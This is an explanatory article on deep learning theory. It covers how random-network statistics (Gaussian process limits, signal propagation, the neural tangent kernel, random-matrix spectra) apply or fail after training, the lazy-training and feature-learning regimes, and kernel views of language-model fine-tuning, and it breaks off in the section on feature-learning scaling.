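# How training moves neural networks away from the random state that statistical theories describe

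## What theories of random networks assume and predict

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by adjustable weights, then adds the products and a constant, called its bias, to get its preactivation. It applies a fixed nonlinear function to the preactivation to get its activation. A layer's width is its number of units, and a network's depth is its number of layers.

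Before training, software sets a network's weights to random numbers. This starting state is called the initialisation. Training then changes the weights in many small steps, each in a direction that reduces the network's error on some example data. At initialisation the weights are independent of the data and of one another, so mathematicians can predict a good deal about the network without looking at its weights. After training the weights depend on the data and on one another, and the original proofs no longer apply. Some predictions may still hold, because the theory rests on several assumptions that support different predictions, and training can break these assumptions one at a time.

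### Why many independent parts give simple laws

In 100 tosses of a fair coin, the share of heads typically differs from one half by about 0.05. In a million tosses, the typical difference is 0.0005. The average of $n$ independent quantities with the same finite variance has a standard deviation $\sqrt{n}$ times smaller than that of a single one, so an average over many parts is nearly the same on every draw, which is called concentration. The central limit theorem describes the small variation that remains. A suitably scaled sum of many independent terms is approximately Gaussian for almost any distribution of the individual terms.

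Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that neural networks suit the approach of statistical mechanics, which predicts summary statistics rather than the motion of each particle. Particles interact, so simple laws don't require full independence. Averages also become stable when the parts depend on each other weakly enough, which matters for trained networks.

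In a randomly initialised layer the independent parts are the weights. Unit $i$ receives activations $x_1, \dots, x_n$ from the $n$ units below and computes the preactivation

$$h_i = \sum_{j=1}^{n} w_{ij}\,x_j + b_i .$$

Suppose the weights are independent draws with mean zero and variance $\sigma_w^2/n$, and the biases are independent draws with mean zero and variance $\sigma_b^2$. The variance of $h_i$ is then $\sigma_b^2$ plus $\sigma_w^2$ times the average squared activation. The width $n$ cancels out, whereas preactivations would grow in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$ if the variance of each weight stayed constant as the layer grew. The designer chooses $\sigma_w^2$, the weight-variance factor.

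### Gaussian preactivations

Neal (1996), in *Priors for Infinite Networks*, let the number of units in a single hidden layer go to infinity. The motivation was Bayesian, since a distribution over weights implies a distribution over the functions a network computes, and a statistician should know what that distribution over functions looks like before fitting any data. Each hidden unit adds an independent term of finite variance to the output, so the central limit theorem makes the output Gaussian in the limit. The outputs on any finite set of inputs are also jointly Gaussian, which makes the random function a Gaussian process. Its covariance function, or kernel, describes it completely by giving, for each pair of inputs, how closely their outputs vary together.

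The Gaussian limit requires weights with finite variance. Neal (2022) pointed out in a later lecture, *MCMC Training of Bayesian Neural Networks*, that under Gaussian weights each hidden unit's output weight shrinks to zero as the layer widens, so no unit matters individually. Independent weights from a heavy-tailed distribution such as the Cauchy, rescaled by $1/n$, also give a well-defined infinite-width limit, but it is not Gaussian, and some individual units keep a visible effect on the output.

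Extending the result to deep networks took until 2017 and 2018. All the units in the second hidden layer receive the same first-layer activations, which leaves them slightly dependent on one another at any finite width, so the central limit theorem's assumption of independence holds only approximately in later layers. Lee, Bahri and colleagues avoided this problem in *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* (2017) by taking the widths to infinity one layer at a time, so that each layer's input is already exactly Gaussian. In *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Matthews, Rowland and colleagues proved the harder case, in which all layers widen together, possibly at different rates. Their proof requires independent Gaussian weights, a fixed number of layers, and a nonlinear function that grows no faster than a straight line, a condition that nearly every commonly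 used function meets.

If the weights are Gaussian, a preactivation is exactly Gaussian at any width, given the activations in the layer below. Its variance depends on those activations, so it differs between random draws of the network. As width increases, this second source of randomness shrinks because the variance concentrates around a fixed value.

The infinite-width limit can describe finite networks well. Matthews and colleagues compared Bayesian predictions from finite networks with those of the matching Gaussian process and found close agreement on five of six datasets, although the amount of computation required limited the comparison to small networks and datasets.

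### How signals travel through depth

The kernel of each layer follows from the kernel of the layer below. Lee and colleagues noted that their formula for this was the same recursion that Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, had derived by methods from physics. Poole's group followed two quantities, the size of a signal and the similarity of two signals. Let $q^l$ be the mean square of the preactivations in layer $l$, let $\phi$ be the nonlinear function, and let $z$ be a standard Gaussian variable. Then

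$$q^{l} = \sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}_z\!\left[\phi\!\left(\sqrt{q^{l-1}}\,z\right)^2\right] + \sigma_b^2 .$$

The formula replaces an average over thousands of units with an average over one bell curve, and it contains no individual weights. For the S-shaped function tanh, $q^l$ settles at a fixed value $q^*$, often within four layers. Simulated networks 1,000 units wide matched the formula closely.

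A companion formula tracks the correlation between the preactivations that two different inputs produce. Two identical inputs stay identical, so a correlation of 1 always reproduces itself. Whether two nearly identical inputs draw together or apart depends on the slope of the correlation formula at that point,

$$\chi_1 = \sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}_z\!\left[\phi'\!\left(\sqrt{q^*}\,z\right)^2\right].$$

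When $\chi_1$ is below 1, the network is in an ordered phase, where any two inputs grow more alike from layer to layer until they become indistinguishable in the deep layers. When $\chi_1$ is above 1, the network is in a chaotic phase, where small differences between inputs grow. An initialisation with $\chi_1 = 1$ is critical. Correlations settle much more slowly than sizes, taking about 20 layers in Poole and colleagues' tanh networks.

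Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Information Propagation*, used this to make a prediction about training. The gap between a correlation and its final value shrinks exponentially with depth, over a characteristic number of layers that equals $-1/\log\chi_1$ in the ordered phase. This number is about 9.5 at $\chi_1 = 0.9$ and infinite at the critical point. They trained fully connected networks of 10 to 300 layers on two standard sets of small images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (photographs of objects), and found that training worked up to a depth of roughly six times the characteristic number. At $\chi_1 = 0.9$, the limit would be about 57 layers. The factor of six comes from these experiments and is not derived from the theory.

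These theories need one more assumption to predict gradients, which determine how training changes each weight. Gradients travel backwards through the same weight matrices that carried the signal forwards, but the calculation treats the backward weights as a fresh independent draw. It predicts that the mean square of the gradient is multiplied by $\chi_1$ at each layer on the way back. Although the independence assumption is false, this prediction fitted measurements in random networks 240 layers deep and 300 units wide, with some deviation near the critical point.

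### A worked case: the ReLU network

The most convenient example uses the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which passes positive numbers through unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Schoenholz and colleagues left it out of their framework because its outputs have no upper bound, so that for some settings $q^l$ never reaches a fixed value. Without biases, however, the recursion collapses to a single multiplication. A preactivation in a random network is as likely to be negative as positive, so ReLU deletes half of its mean square, and

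$$q^{l} = \frac{\sigma_w^2}{2}\,q^{l-1}.$$

Setting $\sigma_w^2 = 2$ preserves the signal's mean square at every depth. At 2.2, the mean square grows by a factor of 1.1 per layer, or about 117 over 50 layers. At 1.8, each layer multiplies it by 0.9, leaving about 0.005 of the original after 50 layers. A ten per cent error in the starting value is therefore harmless in a shallow network but can make the signal explode or vanish in a deep one.

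He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, derived the value 2 in this way and tested it on image classifiers. The earlier rule, derived for linear units, amounted to a factor of 1, which halves the mean square at every layer. At 22 layers both rules worked, though the error started falling sooner with the new one. At 30 layers the network using the new rule trained, while the one using the older rule stalled completely.

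Hanin and Rolnick (2018) proved in *How to Start Training* that a factor of 2 preserves the mean squared length of a signal, averaged over random draws, for any fixed input and at any width. They also found that one standard option in the popular Keras and PyTorch libraries did not produce this factor, because at the time it cut off the Gaussian at two standard deviations. The cut removes about 23 per cent of the variance and so lowers the factor to about 1.55. After 50 layers, the mean squared length is roughly three millionths of its original value.

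Even when the average over random draws is preserved, a particular network may not behave like that average. Hanin and Rolnick showed that fluctuations in length grow exponentially with the sum of the reciprocals of the layer widths, which is depth divided by width when all layers have the same width. Let $M$ be the mean squared activation in a layer. With Gaussian weights, each layer of width $n$ preserves the average of $M$ and multiplies the average of $M^2$ by $1 + 5/n$. In a network 50 layers deep and 100 wide, the standard deviation of $M$ across draws is about 3.2 times its mean, so most draws have far less signal than the average and a few have far more. At a width of 10,000, the standard deviation is 16 per cent of the mean. $M$ therefore stays close to its mean in most draws only when width is large compared with depth.

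Their experiments support this for the beginning of training. Networks with layers alternating between 30 and 10 units have the same sum of reciprocals of their widths as networks with 15 units in every layer, and at each depth the two took about the same time to reach 20 per cent accuracy on MNIST. Networks 20 units wide reached it faster. Residual networks, in which each block adds its output to its input, largely avoid the problem, because scaling the blocks to control the average length also controls the fluctuations.

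A random network can keep its signals at a stable size and still lose the differences between its inputs. *Sample Variance Decay in Randomly Initialized ReLU Networks* (2019) splits the total variance of the preactivations into variation between inputs and variation between random draws of the network. In wide ReLU networks with a factor of 2, the total stays constant, but the variation between inputs vanishes with depth. The correlation formula gives two inputs at right angles a correlation of about 0.32 after one ReLU layer and 0.87 after ten. The network is critical because $\chi_1$ is exactly 1, but the inputs still converge, though more slowly than exponentially.

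### The neural tangent kernel

Everything so far concerns a network that nobody has yet trained. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, introduced a second kernel that connects the random starting state to training itself. Take a network with a single output $f(x)$ and parameters $\theta_1, \theta_2, \dots$, meaning all its weights and biases. The neural tangent kernel, or NTK, is

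$$\Theta(x,x') = \sum_p \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial \theta_p}\,\frac{\partial f(x')}{\partial \theta_p}.$$

It measures how far a training step on one input changes the output on another. Suppose training takes a small step, with learning rate $\eta$, to reduce the loss $L$ on the example $x'$. Each parameter moves in proportion to its own gradient at $x'$, and the output at $x$ responds to each move in proportion to the gradient at $x$. Adding up the responses gives

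$$\Delta f(x) \approx -\eta\,\Theta(x,x')\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial f(x')}.$$

A training step on $x'$ changes the output at $x$ strongly if $\Theta(x,x')$ is large and not at all if it is zero. This formula holds for any network at any moment, provided the step is small enough. But the kernel generally changes during training, because the gradients depend on the parameters.

Jacot and colleagues proved two theorems about the NTK that later writers often conflate. In the first, the NTK at initialisation converges to a deterministic function as the widths go to infinity. This function depends only on the depth, the nonlinear function and the initial variances, so two random draws of a very wide network have practically the same NTK. In the second, the NTK stays constant throughout training in the same limit. The second theorem requires a bound on the total strength of the training signal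 and a smoother nonlinear function than the first. The smoothness requirement formally excludes ReLU, although Jacot and colleagues doubt that it is necessary. The second theorem also depends on how the weights scale with width, which led to the later argument over whether real networks behave this way.

A constant kernel would make training predictable from its first moment. With squared error as the loss and very small steps, the network's function at time $t$ is

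$$f_t = f^* + e^{-t\Pi}\,(f_0 - f^*),$$

where $f_0$ is the initial function, $f^*$ is the target, and $\Pi$ is the operation that spreads the error at the training examples to other inputs through the kernel. The error splits into independent components, the eigenfunctions of $\Pi$, and a component with eigenvalue $\lambda$ decays as $e^{-\lambda t}$. Take two components with eigenvalues 1 and 0.01. At $t = 5$ less than one per cent of the first remains, against 95 per cent of the second. One could say in advance which patterns the network will learn early and which late, whether it will fit the training data completely (it will, if the kernel is positive definite), and what it will output on inputs it has never met. Few theories of training offer as much, and few are as easy to refute by measurement.

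### The spectrum of a random weight matrix

Random matrix theory supplies a prediction about the weights themselves, which anyone with a copy of a trained model can check without running it. Take a matrix with $N$ rows and $n$ columns, $N$ no larger than $n$, whose entries are independent draws with mean zero and variance $\sigma_w^2/n$. Its singular values say how strongly it stretches signals along a set of perpendicular directions. In 1967 Vladimir Marchenko and Leonid Pastur showed that as $N$ and $n$ grow with their ratio $r = N/n$ held fixed, the histogram of the squared singular values $\lambda$ settles on the curve

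$$\rho(\lambda) = \frac{\sqrt{(\lambda_+ - \lambda)(\lambda - \lambda_-)}}{2\pi\,\sigma_w^2\, r\,\lambda}, \qquad \lambda_\pm = \sigma_w^2\left(1 \pm \sqrt{r}\right)^2,$$

and is zero outside the two edges $\lambda_-$ and $\lambda_+$. With $\sigma_w^2 = 1$ and four times as many columns as rows, every singular value lies between about 0.5 and 1.5. A square matrix spreads them from 0 to 2. The entries need not be Gaussian; independence, equal finite variance and large size are enough for the curve.

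The Marchenko-Pastur law has a sharp upper edge, so a singular value well beyond it (a spike) suggests something other than independent noise. A spectrum that fits the law is consistent with independent weights but does not prove that they are independent, because rotating a matrix's singular vectors, even to match a particular dataset, leaves its singular values unchanged. Independent weights with unequal variances can also change the spectrum's shape, so a poor fit does not by itself show that the network has learned anything.

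### Three properties that can come apart

These results draw on three properties: independent weights, concentration across random draws, and a kernel that stays fixed during training.

The independence assumption is the most fragile. The gradient for weight $w_{ij}$ on a single example is the product of an error signal for unit $i$ and the activation of unit $j$. One row and one column of the update therefore determine all the rest, so a single training step makes the weights dependent in the strict sense. The practical importance of this dependence depends on how large such updates become relative to the original random values.

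Concentration can fail while the weights are still independent, as in the network 50 layers deep and 100 units wide. It can also persist after training has made the weights dependent. In *A Rainbow in Deep Network Black Boxes*, Guth, Ménard and colleagues (2023) trained image classifiers from different random starts. Weights in different layers of a trained network depended strongly on each other, yet the kernels defined by the hidden activations became more similar across runs as width grew. The activations differed between runs mainly by a rotation. So an average can be reproducible after training even though the formula for its value at initialisation no longer holds.

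A tangent kernel can stay fixed during training without being concentrated, that is, nearly the same across random draws. Jacot and colleagues used a toy model whose output is a weighted sum of randomly chosen functions, with only the coefficients trained. The model's gradients do not depend on the coefficients, so its tangent kernel does not change during training. With few functions in the sum, however, the kernel varies widely from draw to draw.

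| Prediction | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Gaussian preactivations | Independent weights of finite variance and large width; in deeper layers, concentration as well |
| ReLU signal size, averaged over random draws | Independent weights |
| Signal size in one particular network | Independent weights and concentration, hence width large compared with depth |
| Marchenko-Pastur spectrum | Independent entries of equal variance in a large matrix |
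| NTK at initialisation, from a formula | Independent weights and concentration |
| Course of training, from the initial NTK | A fixed kernel |

The last prediction does not strictly need the other two properties, because a researcher can measure the NTK of a particular network and use it instead of the formula. Random initialisation provides independence by construction, and it provides concentration when the network is wide enough for its depth. It cannot guarantee that the kernel stays fixed, because that depends on what happens after the first training step.

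## The view that wide networks stay close to their random start

Whether the kernel stays fixed depends on how far training moves the weights. Jacot and colleagues proved that it stays fixed in the infinite-width limit, and Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019) suggested in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* that many realistic networks train in nearly the same way. If they are right, the statistical description remains useful long after the first training step, because the trained network is the random network plus a small correction determined by the initial kernel.

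### Small weight changes that add up

The argument is easiest to follow in a network with one hidden layer of $n$ units and a single output,

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i\,\phi(w_i\cdot x),$$

where each $a_i$ and each entry of $w_i$ starts as an independent standard Gaussian number. The $n$ terms have random signs and largely cancel, so their sum is of order $\sqrt{n}$ and the initial output is of order 1.

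The gradients of the output are

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_i} = \frac{\phi(w_i\cdot x)}{\sqrt{n}}, \qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial w_i} = \frac{a_i\,\phi'(w_i\cdot x)\,x}{\sqrt{n}},$$

and both are of order $1/\sqrt{n}$. Take one training step on the input $x$, with a learning rate $\eta$ of order 1 and an error signal $e = \partial L/\partial f$. Each weight moves by $-\eta e$ times its gradient, which is again of order $1/\sqrt{n}$. The changes in the output weights $a_i$ alone then move the output by

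$$\Delta f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_i}\,\Delta a_i = -\eta e\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\phi(w_i\cdot x)^2 .$$

Squares are never negative, so the terms cannot cancel and this average is of order 1. The weights $w_i$ contribute a similar amount. At a width of 10,000, a typical weight moves by only about one per cent of its initial size, yet the output changes by about as much as its initial value. This happens because the units start with random signs and their contributions largely cancel, while the gradient step pushes every unit in the direction that reduces the error, so the small changes add up.

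Because the weights move so little, the gradients barely change either. The second derivatives for each unit are of order $1/\sqrt{n}$. In a Taylor expansion they multiply two weight changes of order $1/\sqrt{n}$ each, and adding up $n$ units leaves a total of order $1/\sqrt{n}$. For large $n$ one can drop this term and write

$$f(x;\theta) \approx f(x;\theta_0) + \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0),$$

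where $\theta_0$ denotes the initial weights. The network is still a nonlinear function of its input, but it has become a linear function of its weights. Its initial gradients act as a fixed set of random features, and training only decides how to combine them.

Lee and colleagues proved that, for squared error on a fixed dataset, the gap between the network and its linear model stays of order $1/\sqrt{n}$ however long training lasts. The result assumes that the infinite-width kernel is positive definite and that the learning rate is below $2/(\lambda_{\min}+\lambda_{\max})$, where $\lambda_{\min}$ and $\lambda_{\max}$ are that kernel's smallest and largest eigenvalues. Under these conditions the training error shrinks exponentially, so the weights move only a limited distance in total.

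Experiments gave this view some support. Lee and colleagues trained a ReLU network with five hidden layers, each 2,048 units wide, to tell horses from planes in 256 CIFAR-10 images. The linear model predicted the paths of individual outputs and weights. They also trained a residual network with 1,024 channels per layer on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, and its accuracy over time closely followed that of its linear counterpart. Jacot and colleagues tested the theory more directly on 512 handwritten digits. They chose a target that differed from the network's initial function by a single eigenfunction of the kernel, so the theory predicted that the network would move to the target in a straight line. Networks 100, 1,000 and 10,000 units wide all strayed from the line, but the wider ones strayed less.

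All three properties of the random state would then hold in practice. Training does make the weights depend on one another, but the dependent part is too small to disturb the averages, which stay concentrated, and the kernel stays fixed. However, the hidden layers also represent each input almost exactly as they did before training, so the network learns no features. This is the main reason many researchers doubt that the theory describes the networks people use.

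### Output scale matters as well as width

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, gave this behaviour its name, lazy training, and argued that width is not its real cause. They compared two effects of a single training step: the relative fall in the loss and the relative change in the gradients. Training is lazy when the loss falls substantially before the gradients have had time to change. For squared error this happens when

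$$\kappa = \|f_0 - y\|\,\frac{\|\nabla^2 f_0\|}{\|\nabla f_0\|^2}$$

is much smaller than 1. Here $f_0$ stands for the initial outputs on the training data, $y$ for the targets, and the derivatives are with respect to the weights. The first factor is the distance the outputs have to travel, and the second compares the model's curvature with its slope. A small $\kappa$ guarantees lazy training, although training can be lazy without it.

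Width does not appear in the formula. Multiplying the output of any smooth model by a constant $\alpha$ multiplies its curvature by $\alpha$ and its squared slope by $\alpha^2$, so if the initial output is zero, $\kappa$ falls in proportion to $1/\alpha$. When $\alpha$ is large, the model can reach the target with a tiny change in its weights, and any smooth function is approximately linear over such a small distance.

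Width enters through the conventions for scaling the output. For a two-layer network of width $n$ whose sum over units carries a multiplier $\alpha(n)$, Chizat and colleagues showed that $\kappa$ is at most of order

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}} + \frac{1}{n\,\alpha(n)} .$$

When $\alpha(n) = 1/\sqrt{n}$, both terms vanish as the network widens, and training becomes lazy. When $\alpha(n) = 1/n$, the second term stays at 1 for every width, so the guarantee never applies. The units then still move substantially, even in the infinite-width limit.

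Simon and colleagues reproduced a small experiment by Chizat's group that shows the difference. A student network with 200 hidden ReLU units learns to imitate a teacher network with three. The inputs are two-dimensional, so each unit's incoming weights can be drawn as an arrow. The student's output is $\alpha/n$ times the sum over its $n$ units. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the arrows grew considerably and gathered around the teacher's three directions. With $\alpha = 30$, the lazy case, they hardly moved, even though the loss fell. The standard $1/\sqrt{n}$ scaling corresponds to $\alpha \approx 14$ at this width, so $\alpha = 30$ is about twice the standard output scale and $\alpha = 0.1$ is less than a hundredth of it.

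Enlarging the initial weights has the same effect, because doubling all the weights of a two-layer ReLU network without biases quadruples its output. In the original version, Chizat and colleagues varied the size of the initial weights in a network with 50 hidden units, trained on 1,000 examples with 100-dimensional inputs. The error on new data rose as the initial weights grew, until it levelled off at the error of the linear model.

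Chizat and colleagues found a similar loss of performance in image classifiers. A widened VGG-11, a standard convolutional network, reached 89.7 per cent test accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ordinary training and 61.7 per cent in the lazy regime. For a residual network, the figures were 91.0 and 56.7 per cent. Part of this gap comes from poor optimisation, since the lazy VGG-11 correctly classified only 61.0 per cent of its own training images. They traced that failure to a badly conditioned linear problem, in which some components of the error shrink extremely slowly. They also cited a specially designed linearised network that reached 77.4 per cent, still well below the ordinary classifiers. They concluded that sufficiently wide networks may well be lazy, but that the networks that perform well are far from that limit.

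In *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks*, however, Geiger, Spigler and colleagues (2020) found that fully connected networks generally performed better with lazy training, while convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 did better when they learned features. They started from the usual $1/\sqrt{n}$ scaling and varied an additional output multiplier over 11 orders of magnitude. The boundary between lazy training and feature learning lay at a multiplier of order $1/\sqrt{n}$, which brings the total output scale to $1/n$, in line with Chizat's formula. On both sides of the boundary, the differences between trained networks from different random starts shrank in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so concentration survived in these experiments whether or not the kernel stayed fixed.

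### Corrections at finite width

Real networks have finite width, so their kernels do change. In the two-layer network the kernel is an average over units,

$$\Theta(x,x') = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\phi(w_i\cdot x)\,\phi(w_i\cdot x') + a_i^2\,\phi'(w_i\cdot x)\,\phi'(w_i\cdot x')\,x\cdot x'\Big].$$

The kernel changes only by order $1/n$, although each term in the average changes by order $1/\sqrt{n}$. The change in $a_i^2$ is mostly $2a_i\,\Delta a_i$, and the sign of $a_i$ is random and almost unrelated to $\Delta a_i$, so increases in some units offset decreases in others. The first product behaves the same way because the change in $w_i$ is proportional to $a_i$.

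Lee and colleagues could prove only that the kernel changes during training by at most order $1/\sqrt{n}$, but the changes they measured were closer to $1/n$. A network's initial kernel differs from the infinite-width formula by order $1/\sqrt{n}$. At a width $n$ of 10,000, the change during training is therefore roughly 0.01 per cent, while the initial difference from the formula is roughly 1 per cent. This explains why they could predict a finite network's training more accurately from its own measured kernel than from the theoretical one.

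Calculating the change exactly requires more than the kernel. *Neural Tangent Kernel: A Survey* (2022) describes an infinite chain of equations for training on squared error. The NTK changes at a rate given by a third-order kernel multiplied by the remaining error, the third-order kernel changes at a rate given by a fourth-order one, and so on. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (Roberts and Yaida, 2021, based on research with Boris Hanin) truncates the chain by expanding the trained network's behaviour in powers of $1/n$. To first order, only the output and its first three derivatives with respect to the weights matter. Feature learning, which the infinite-width theory rules out, already appears at this order.

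Depth makes the corrections larger because they accumulate from layer to layer. Hanin and Nica (2019), in *Finite Depth and Width Corrections to the Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved how this works in fully connected ReLU networks. Let $L$ be the depth and $n_0$ the number of inputs. For a fixed input $x$, and up to constant factors,

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[\Theta(x,x)^2]}{\mathbb{E}[\Theta(x,x)]^2} \sim e^{5L/n}, \qquad \frac{\mathbb{E}[\Delta\Theta(x,x)]}{\mathbb{E}[\Theta(x,x)]} \sim \frac{L^2}{n\,n_0}\,e^{5L/n},$$

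where $\Delta\Theta$ is the change after one training step on $x$, per unit of learning rate. The first formula measures how much the kernel varies between random draws, and the second how fast training starts to move it. At fixed depth the second expression shrinks as $1/n$, in agreement with the two-layer calculation. If depth grows in proportion to width, however, the kernel varies between draws no matter how large the network becomes. It also moves appreciably during training if the number of inputs grows at the same rate. Width alone therefore does not guarantee a fixed kernel, even under the scaling that Jacot's group used.

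Roberts and Yaida treat the depth-to-width ratio $r = L/n$ as the quantity that controls the expansion. The infinite-width theory is accurate when $r$ is close to zero, and the first correction is enough when $r$ is small but not negligible. When $r$ is much larger than 1, the network varies so much between random draws that no simple description works. Their book omits their numerical checks. Guillen, Misof and Gerken (2025), in *Finite-Width Neural Tangent Kernels from Feynman Diagrams*, have since calculated the first-order corrections to the kernel's statistics and found that the corrected statistics match sampled networks at widths of about 20 or more.

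### What the ratio leaves out

Large language models have small depth-to-width ratios. OpenAI's GPT-3 has 96 layers and a width of 12,288, and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers and a width of 16,384, so both ratios are about 0.008. The factor $e^{5L/n}$ is then about 1.04 for both models, compared with 12 for a network 50 layers deep and 100 units wide. Taken at face value, these figures put the models close to the infinite-width theory.

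However, the formula comes from plain networks, in which each layer feeds only the next. Language models are transformers, which have residual connections and combine information from different words through a mechanism called attention. Hanin and Nica left residual and convolutional networks to future work. Roberts and Yaida did analyse residual connections and found that they let a network tolerate a larger ratio, which would strengthen the case for the theory. But it is not obvious what to count as a layer, because each transformer layer contains several weight matrices in sequence, so the effective depth exceeds 96 or 126. Simon and colleagues also note that attention has other sizes, such as the number of attention heads, the size of each head and the length of the text, each with its own large-size limit.

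A more serious difficulty is that the ratio ignores the output scale. The two student networks in the teacher experiment each had two layers of weights and 200 hidden units, so both had a ratio of 0.01, close to that of GPT-3, but one was lazy and the other completely reorganised its hidden layer. Engineers can also choose the scaling. For example, the maximal update parameterization (μP) sets initial weights and learning rates so that every layer keeps learning features as width grows.

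The learning rate matters for the same reason. The theorem of Lee and colleagues covers only rates below a threshold, and their experiments used small ones. Hanin and Nica noted that wide networks trained with large initial learning rates often outperform the kernel's predictions. The theorem also assumes that the dataset stays fixed as the width grows, and in the experiments the linear model's error grew with the size of the dataset. Language models train on trillions of words and word fragments, so even a width of 16,384 may not be large in the sense the theorem requires. A small ratio means that one source of error is small in plain networks, but a particular language model may still have moved far from its random start.

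### Fine-tuning language models

The view has its best support today in fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model on a smaller, specific task. Chizat's criterion suggests why, since its first factor is the distance between the initial outputs and the targets, which is small for a pretrained model that can already nearly do the task.

In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) tested the idea on RoBERTa-base, a model trained to fill in missing words. They used 14 language tasks with 16 or 64 training examples per class, and drew five training sets for each. A prompt turned each task into a fill-in-the-blank problem. To classify a film review, for instance, the model chose between "great" and "terrible" to complete a sentence added to the review. The researchers then calculated the NTK at the pretrained weights and compared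 its predictions with the results of real fine-tuning.

The kernel consistently solved 12 of the 14 tasks, meaning that it reached at least 90 per cent of the performance of fine-tuning. Some of the results with 64 examples per class, for fine-tuning with stochastic gradient descent, show the range:

| Task | Accuracy after fine-tuning (%) | Accuracy with the kernel (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) | 89.7 | 89.2 |
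| Topic of news articles (AG News) | 86.8 | 85.6 |
| Whether one sentence implies another (SNLI) | 77.3 | 65.5 |
| Type of question (TREC) | 93.2 | 77.8 |

A good kernel score shows only that the initial gradients contain enough information for the task, and fine-tuning might still reach its solution by a different route. Malladi and colleagues therefore checked whether the linear model reproduced at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning, and whether the kernel stayed roughly the same. Eight of the 14 tasks consistently passed all the tests. The thresholds were lenient, so these results are better described as roughly linear than as linear, and the researchers acknowledged the leniency by urging readers to look at the underlying numbers. For example, they counted the kernel as fixed if its entries changed by a relative distance of less than 2 on average, although an entry that doubles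 has changed by only 1.

The kernel did badly on the question-type task, where the prompt was just a colon and gave the model little indication of what to do. Across six tasks, removing the prompt widened the gap between kernel and fine-tuning from about 3 percentage points to as much as 16. The learning rate probably mattered as well. On news topics the kernel performed well, but fine-tuning with Adam, the most common optimiser for language models, did not behave linearly. Malladi and colleagues suggest that a very small learning rate would have kept it linear, and that the rate with the best accuracy was too large for that.

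Later work has both used and qualified the approximation. Simon and colleagues cite these experiments and a 2025 paper by Ren and Sutherland as evidence that fine-tuning is close to linear. *Curvature-Guided LoRA* (2026) uses the linear approximation to improve low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that saves resources by freezing the pretrained matrices and training a small correction to each. In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) point out that ordinary fine-tuning is not always linear, and add a penalty of $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2$ to hold the weights near their pretrained values $\theta_0$.

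Without the penalty, the bound on the distance the weights travel grows in proportion to the training time $t$. The penalty replaces $t$ with $(1-e^{-\lambda t})/\lambda$, which never exceeds $1/\lambda$. For $\lambda = 0.1$ and $t = 100$, the factor is about 10 instead of 100. However, the bound on the difference between the outputs of the real and linear models still grows with time, and too strong a penalty harms performance. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues also report that where the linear model fits well, the kernel's eigenvalues correlate strongly with the success of LoRA, so an engineer could compare options before training. The paper's title overstates what the theorems prove, because the penalty itself helps to produce the linearity.

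A fine-tuned model is not close to random, even if its kernel stays roughly fixed during fine-tuning. The kernel in these studies comes from gradients at the pretrained weights, which already depend on an enormous amount of text, so the formula for a random network's kernel cannot predict it. Prompt wording helped because the model had already learned what the words mean, which is further evidence that the model was not close to random. Of the three properties, the fine-tuning results support only a roughly fixed kernel. They provide no evidence that the weights are still independent, and because Malladi and colleagues used a single pretrained model, their experiments cannot show whether another random start would have led to a similar kernel.

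## The view that a different large-width limit describes training

A fixed kernel can describe some fine-tuning, but it cannot explain why pretraining helps. Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, proved that a network pretrained in the kernel limit has no advantage over one with random weights when it is given a new output layer and trained on another task, even if that training adjusts every layer. They considered this a fatal weakness in the NTK as a model of practice. Simon and colleagues, including Arthur Jacot, who introduced the NTK, agree that the kernel limit is probably the wrong one to study.

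Both groups still use the infinite-width limit. They argue that with a different output scale, simple laws for averages also apply to networks that learn features.

### Making every unit move

Take the two-layer network again, with the same random initial weights, but divide its output by $n$ instead of $\sqrt{n}$:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i\,\phi(w_i\cdot x).$$

The gradient for each weight is now of order $1/n$, so a learning rate of order 1 would barely change a wide network. Raise the learning rate to $\eta n$, and one step on the input $x$ with error signal $e$ gives

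$$a_i \to a_i - \eta e\,\phi(w_i\cdot x), \qquad w_i \to w_i - \eta e\,a_i\,\phi'(w_i\cdot x)\,x .$$

The width no longer appears, so every unit moves by an amount of order 1. The output changes about as much as in the kernel limit, but each unit must move $\sqrt{n}$ times further to produce that change. At a width of 10,000, a typical weight changes by about its initial size, rather than by one per cent of it.

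The linear approximation fails for the same reason. Each unit's second derivatives are of order $1/n$ and multiply weight changes of order 1, so the sum over $n$ units doesn't shrink with width. The kernel also changes, because it contains an average involving $a_i^2$, whose change includes $(\Delta a_i)^2$. These squares are never negative, so they cannot cancel across units, and each is of order 1 rather than order $1/n$ as under the kernel scaling.

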